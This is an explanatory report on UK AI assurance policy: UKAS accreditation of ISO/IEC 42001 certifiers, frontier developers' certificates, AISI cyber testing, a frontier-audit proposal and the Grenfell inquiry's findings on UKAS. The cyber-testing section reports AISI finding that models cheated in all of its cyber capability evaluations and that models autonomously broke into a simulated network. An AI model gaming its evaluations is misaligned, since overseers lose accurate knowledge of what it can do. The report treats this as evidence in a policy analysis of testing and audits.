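The third task may matter most to auditors. In DSIT's research, assurance firms complained that clients withheld information about their systems, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because they didn't know what an auditor would need. An agreed list of what auditors need would make it harder for clients to claim they didn't know. The list would still be voluntary, like the code of ethics, unless the government found a way to enforce it.

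The registration process goes further than DSIT's original plan, which left any registration scheme until after the first year's work. BCS had campaigned for registration and now leads the group that will design it. Several other members also have something to gain, since BSI sells audits and UKAS charges for accreditation. These organisations know how such schemes work, so it would be hard to leave them out. But their involvement makes the few members with nothing to sell, and the buyers in techUK's advisory group, largely responsible for asking whether a new credential is worth its cost.

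### The fund and the measurement centre

DSIT also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. On 29 January 2026, the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund but did not say how much of the £11 million it would receive.

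The centre will develop and validate technical assurance tools and help companies and researchers test their own. In the long run, this could help accreditation more than anything the consortium has been asked to write. If NPL can establish a reliable way to measure, for example, how often a recruitment program marks down applicants with career breaks, a laboratory could run the test and UKAS could assess whether it did so competently. This would also help show whether the product itself works, a question DSIT left out. NPL has announced the centre's purpose, but the centre is less than a year old and there is no sign yet of a test that UKAS could accredit laboratories to carry out.

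techUK called a meeting in London on 28 September 2026 to review the roadmap's first year. In the announcement, *One year on* (2026), it described work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements as under way. It also said the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The agenda included what the innovation fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the spring date had slipped. Accreditation had no session of its own. techUK published this agenda in advance, but there seems to be no public account of what the meeting concluded.

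### Under the present government

GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a document of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The site routinely adds such labels after a change of government, so the label doesn't mean that Andy Burnham's government, also Labour, has dropped the policy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium in June, is still the AI minister and now attends cabinet.

It is less clear who is in charge of AI assurance. When the UK government broke up DSIT in July, it moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office but didn't mention assurance in its fact sheet. In September, techUK still described the consortium as "supported by DSIT."

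Narayan's main policy statement since then, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), went to Parliament on 12 October. It covers testing by the AI Security Institute, plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and the use of AI to find weaknesses in government software. It doesn't mention the roadmap, the consortium or accreditation. This is only weak evidence of a change in position, because a statement about security threats wouldn't normally discuss a professional code of ethics. But Narayan did argue in it that the country can't rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. The same argument supports independent assurance, but Narayan's solution was a team of government scientists.

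The government appears to be continuing the assurance programme it inherited while putting its money and attention into the AI Security Institute. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, about eleven times the entire assurance fund. The institute's work will include developing technical standards. In a speech earlier that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government has not said publicly whether it agrees with DSIT that accreditation should wait.

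### What digital identity had

The government has already used UKAS to help build a new market in digital identity. Suppose the Leeds company hires a British programmer and has to check that they are allowed to work in the UK. A manager can look at the programmer's passport in person, or the company can pay an identity provider, whose app compares a scan of the passport with a photo of the programmer's face.

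The government first wrote the rules. In February 2021 it published a draft of the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework, which set out how providers should check identities, protect data and deal with fraud. It revised the draft in stages as companies tried it out. Private certification bodies, rather than officials, audited the providers. UKAS ran a pilot to accredit those bodies under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products and services. The certificate therefore covers the identity service that the Leeds company is buying, not just the provider's management.

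Certified providers then went on a public list that employers could consult. From April 2022 the Home Office let employers check British and Irish passports digitally to confirm a worker's right to work, and in its guidance steered them towards certified providers. An employer that carries out the check correctly is protected from a fine if the worker turns out not to have that right. Landlords got a similar option for checking tenants.

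Certifiers and providers had been working with the framework for years before Parliament made accreditation part of the law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act requires the government to publish the framework and keep a register of providers. To join, a provider needs a certificate from a body that UKAS has accredited for this work. The Act lets ministers remove providers from the register, and it lets public authorities share information with registered providers when a person asks for an identity check. Unregistered firms can still sell identity services, but without the advantages of registration.

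AI certification has a rulebook of sorts in ISO/IEC 42001, but an international committee wrote it for organisations of every type, and the British government can't rewrite it when it finds a problem. The standard also doesn't set a level of performance. The trust framework could be more specific because it deals with a narrower question, whether the person holding the phone is the person pictured in the passport. That question has a right answer, so testers can count how often an app gets it wrong.

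Buyers can look up accredited certifiers in UKAS's directory and use CertCheck to find accredited certification, so something like a register exists. But no government department keeps a list of approved AI companies or assurance firms, and a UKAS listing brings no legal advantages like those identity providers get.

AI certification mainly lacks an official reason for organisations to buy it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. This demand is real, although techUK represents firms that sell assurance and gives no figures. But it is demand for assurance in general, so the hospital trust might accept a completed questionnaire or a certificate from an unaccredited firm, and nothing in the government's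 plans would stop it.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical national infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them, giving the government a list of suppliers to hire from. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. UKAS could not certify the firms itself, because the law bars it from competing with the bodies it accredits. It could instead accredit the firms as testing or inspection bodies, or accredit certifiers to check them.

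Narayan is considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, so that operators of essential services understand AI risks better and protect against them. If the final law required those operators to get their AI independently checked, the government's undertaking to UKAS would commit it to specifying accredited bodies wherever accreditation covered that kind of check. Narayan has not proposed such a requirement. Officials would also have to decide what the checkers should test, which is much harder for most uses of AI than for matching a face to a passport.

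## What an accredited certificate can show about advanced AI

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most decisions about testing to the company that wants the certificate. The certificate therefore shows only that the company's management system met the standard at the time of the audit, within the scope written on the certificate. Accreditation adds a judgement about the certifier. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described accreditation as confirming a certifier's "competence, impartiality and consistent approach", but neither UKAS nor the certifier has vouched for the AI itself.

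UKAS isn't always this careful. Its web page about AI describes accreditation as "ensuring that AI systems are rigorously tested and validated before deployment". Accredited laboratories might do such testing one day, but the only certification the page discusses is ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors for that standard ask the Leeds company how it tests its recruitment program and sample the records, but they have no pass mark for the program itself. The page is out of date (it still describes ISO/IEC 42006 as unfinished), so UKAS might word it differently now. But UKAS also wrote in the BSI announcement that the standard's framework ensures "that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles of good practice".

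EY CertifyPoint states on a quality-management certificate for Google's cloud business that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified". That certificate is for a different standard, but EY CertifyPoint's reason, that its auditors only look at samples, applies equally to AI management.

### Which AI developers have one

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Anthropic (2025) names its certifier and the certifier's accreditation body, as does Microsoft for its Azure certificate. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* give a scope but don't name a certifier. Microsoft (2025) also reported a separate certificate for its office assistant, and IBM has one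 for its Granite models.

| Developer | Published scope | Certifier | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", with no list of products | Schellman | ANAB |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as producer and provider | Not named | Not named |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named | Not named |
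| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot; separately, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat | Mastermind | International Accreditation Service (IAS) |
| IBM | Granite models | Schellman | Presumably ANAB |

ANAB and IAS are both American. UKAS could still have accredited the certifier that issued OpenAI's or Google's certificate, but it doesn't appear in any of these announcements. So although UKAS now accredits certifiers for this standard, its work may have little direct effect on the companies whose AI worries people most.

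The published scopes are also hard to use. OpenAI's appears to be the broadest, since it includes models as well as products. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table showing which enterprise products fall under which audits, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so a customer can't use it to check whether a particular product is covered. The certificate hasn't necessarily lapsed, because the table seems to be about security and privacy. Google's scope includes the Gemini app but doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops the models that the app runs on. A buyer would need the full certificate to find out whether the auditors looked at how Google trains those models.

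Anthropic lists its certificate on a help page about its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to another page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry dated 21 October 2025 for the certificate, so the certificate was probably still in force nine months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic and Google both say where to find their certificates, and a buyer who cares about scope should read them.

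### What the certificate is good for

The simplest argument for certification is that it makes a company organise its safety work and lets outsiders know that it has. Bologa points out that a certified company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions and respond to problems. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's network, investigators should be able to start with the manager responsible for that risk and a record of what the company had decided to do about it.

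The weakness of this argument is that large developers may already have had all this. Anthropic says that certification built on its existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models, so the auditors may mostly have confirmed what was there. That still has some value, because the auditors return every year and a company that quietly dropped a procedure might have to explain why. But Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements of its certified system, and a certificate doesn't show how rigorous the testing was.

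Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that rigid laws such as the EU's AI Act have difficulty keeping up with the technology, and that standards gave the company structure. Voica has a point, because a rule that companies must reassess their risks doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. But a requirement general enough to suit a video company, a bank and a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) can't be very informative about any of them.

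UKAS argues that accreditation separates certifiers that have passed an outside assessment from those that haven't. This is probably the most useful thing accreditation does for the hospital trust, which can't assess certifiers itself. But it only works if buyers insist on accredited certificates and UKAS assesses certifiers well.

Certification could also be a base for stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes that the US government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and that independent assurers verify compliance. Britain could build a similar system on its existing accredited auditors and the body that supervises them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could supply some of the standards' content. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. But the one year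 of AI work that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs is probably not enough to judge a developer's dangerous-capability tests.

### A certificate next to a model evaluation

Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". It therefore sets no limit on how capable a certified company's models may be, and does not require every developer to run a particular test for dangerous capabilities. A company could build a model that breaks into corporate networks and keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the risk and was dealing with it as planned.

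AISI has tested for that ability. Its researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in, and set three OpenAI models to attack it with their cyber safeguards switched off (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score as 12 out of 12. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a well-guarded real network would be harder to break into.

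OpenAI is one of the certified companies, and the published scope of its certificate includes its models. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether OpenAI had made someone responsible for the risk of cyberattacks, whether it had assessed that risk and whether staff had followed the release procedure. AISI's researchers used the model to attack a network, which the auditor wouldn't do. Their test didn't show how OpenAI makes decisions, or how the public version of the model behaves with its safeguards on.

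The two kinds of check also happen at different intervals. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two models could complete a much harder one. A company that passed its annual audit in April might not have had another visit by then.

A committee writing in 2023 could hardly have set a sensible limit on AI models' hacking ability for 2026, and the tests are still unsettled. In 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. Any pass mark would have to specify how much computing power to allow and what counts as cheating, and it might need revising every few months. These difficulties are a good reason to leave pass marks out of an international standard, and also a reason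 not to describe certified systems as "rigorously tested".

### What a frontier audit would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something between a management audit and a model evaluation. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a frontier developer's safety and security claims are true and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

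Scope is one of the main differences. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can have the whole company audited or leave parts of its business out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, including models it uses internally but hasn't released, because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. A narrow scope lets a small firm start with an audit it can afford, but a frontier developer can afford a broader one and has an incentive to leave out whatever would be hardest to defend.

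The proposal would also give auditors much more access. They could examine the inside of a model, its training, the allocation of computing power and the company's governance records, and they could interview staff. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, may never see the source code. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a leaked model could be very dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

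The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, but at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't fit neatly into any one level, because its auditors examine the organisation, as at the higher levels, but depend heavily on what the company shows them, as at the lower levels.

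Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want a new model or a serious incident to trigger a fresh review. Standards bodies move more slowly than this, and ISO/IEC 42006 came out about 19 months after the standard it supports. But a company's procedures change less often than its models, and Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic assessments for slower-moving matters such as governance. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could reasonably cover part of those assessments.

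The proposal is less definite about money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Certifiers can reply that they could lose their accreditation if they are lenient with clients, and that client fees let the scheme run without much public money. The proposal itself relies on accreditation to keep auditors honest. It includes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the standards. UKAS already does much the same job for certifiers, so its record is a useful guide to how well the idea works.

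### What the Grenfell inquiry found

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Chapter 28 of *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, is about UKAS. UKAS had accredited the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified the cladding panels that were the main reason the fire spread so fast. It had also accredited the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran large-scale fire tests on wall systems containing two brands of insulation found on the tower.

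UKAS didn't keep to its own timetable. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's product schemes every four years, but it reviewed the walls and cladding scheme only once between 2008 and 2016. It planned to watch a large fire test at BRE every year from 2011 to 2016, but the records show that it watched only one, in 2016.

When UKAS did assess the BBA, it tended to check general paperwork rather than the technical work. It looked at whether staff had followed the steps in the client's contract. But the contract with Arconic, which made the panels, listed only topics such as "behaviour under fire", not the work required on each. UKAS therefore couldn't tell whether the BBA had done the work properly.

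UKAS also relied on the bodies it accredited to report their own failures. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire performance in its certificate for one of the insulation products. It didn't tell UKAS or record the problem where an assessor would find it. UKAS's assessors found weaknesses in BRE's internal audits in 2012, 2014 and 2015. BRE improved for a time after UKAS threatened in 2012 not to renew its accreditation, but by 2014 its audits were late again, and UKAS didn't make it investigate why.

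The inquiry was almost as critical of what happened after the fire. When UKAS's assessors visited the BBA in July 2017, they demanded two corrections to the panels' certificate, both of which the BBA was already making. They missed that Arconic's fire certificates were for riveted panels, while the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes, which are folded into shape and fixed differently. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. UKAS's rules allowed this after a two-year gap, but the inquiry called the choice unwise.

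In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor. UKAS then withdrew that version too, because the next routine assessment was close. The same assessor carried out that assessment and made numerous adverse findings, but they focused on BRE's current performance rather than its past failures.

These events are also evidence about certification paid for by the client. The BBA let Arconic negotiate the wording of its certificate, and UKAS had the correspondence on file but didn't question it. The inquiry concluded that building owners could not be confident that certifiers were free from commercial pressure. Accreditation didn't remove that pressure in this case, though a single disaster can't show how common it is or whether a different way of paying would have removed it.

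The inquiry found UKAS's powers "surprisingly limited". UKAS can suspend or withdraw accreditation, but a certifier that dislikes UKAS's findings can give up its accreditation if its customers will accept that. The inquiry called this "a thoroughly unsatisfactory state of affairs".

UKAS accepted in its closing statement that its systems needed improvement, and it told the inquiry that it had changed several policies and procedures. It rewrote its standard terms to make clear that accredited bodies must report serious problems, and that confidentiality doesn't bind UKAS in cases of fraud or danger to health or safety. When the final report came out, UKAS said it had already acted on important lessons and would continue to do so, but it gave no details. Its suspension of the BBA in February 2026 suggests that it will now act against a large client. But that case seems to have been about a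 corporate restructuring, so it isn't good evidence that UKAS has become tougher on technical failings.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The finding that UKAS's assessors looked at documents when they should have looked at fire safety applies most directly to AI, because documents are most of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can examine. UKAS's AI schedules also list only four broad roles that a client might have, so a certifier could do well when UKAS watches it audit a recruitment-software company, then certify a frontier developer whose risks are very different. UKAS could address this by watching the audits of the riskiest clients.

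AI certification relies on companies to tell their certifiers about major changes, and on certifiers to tell UKAS about their own mistakes. Conflicts of interest like the one in 2017 are also likely, because few people have audited AI management systems and UKAS will probably need to hire some of them from the certifiers it assesses. A two-year gap before new assessors review their old firm may be too short if they have to judge work done while they were there.

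It is harder to say whether UKAS will again fall behind on its visits. It watched audits in four countries during the AI pilot, which is better than its record at BRE, but the temptation to skip visits comes later, once a scheme is routine. UKAS's construction committee didn't discuss fire testing after 2000. The technical advisory committee UKAS has set up for AI could make a similar mistake if it spends its time on audit procedure and never discusses dangerous capabilities.

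Designers relied on the claims in the BBA's certificate about how a product would behave in a fire. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no comparable claim about an AI system, so it can't be wrong in the same way. The hospital trust could still be misled if it took the certificate as proof that the program works, and UKAS's statement about rigorous testing makes that misunderstanding more likely.

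The limits on UKAS's powers matter more for advanced AI than they did for cladding. Building regulations applied to Grenfell Tower whether or not anyone was accredited, even if officials enforced them badly. No British law requires a frontier developer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it releases a model. If UKAS withdrew a certifier's accreditation over a careless audit, the developer could keep selling the model while it looked for another certifier.
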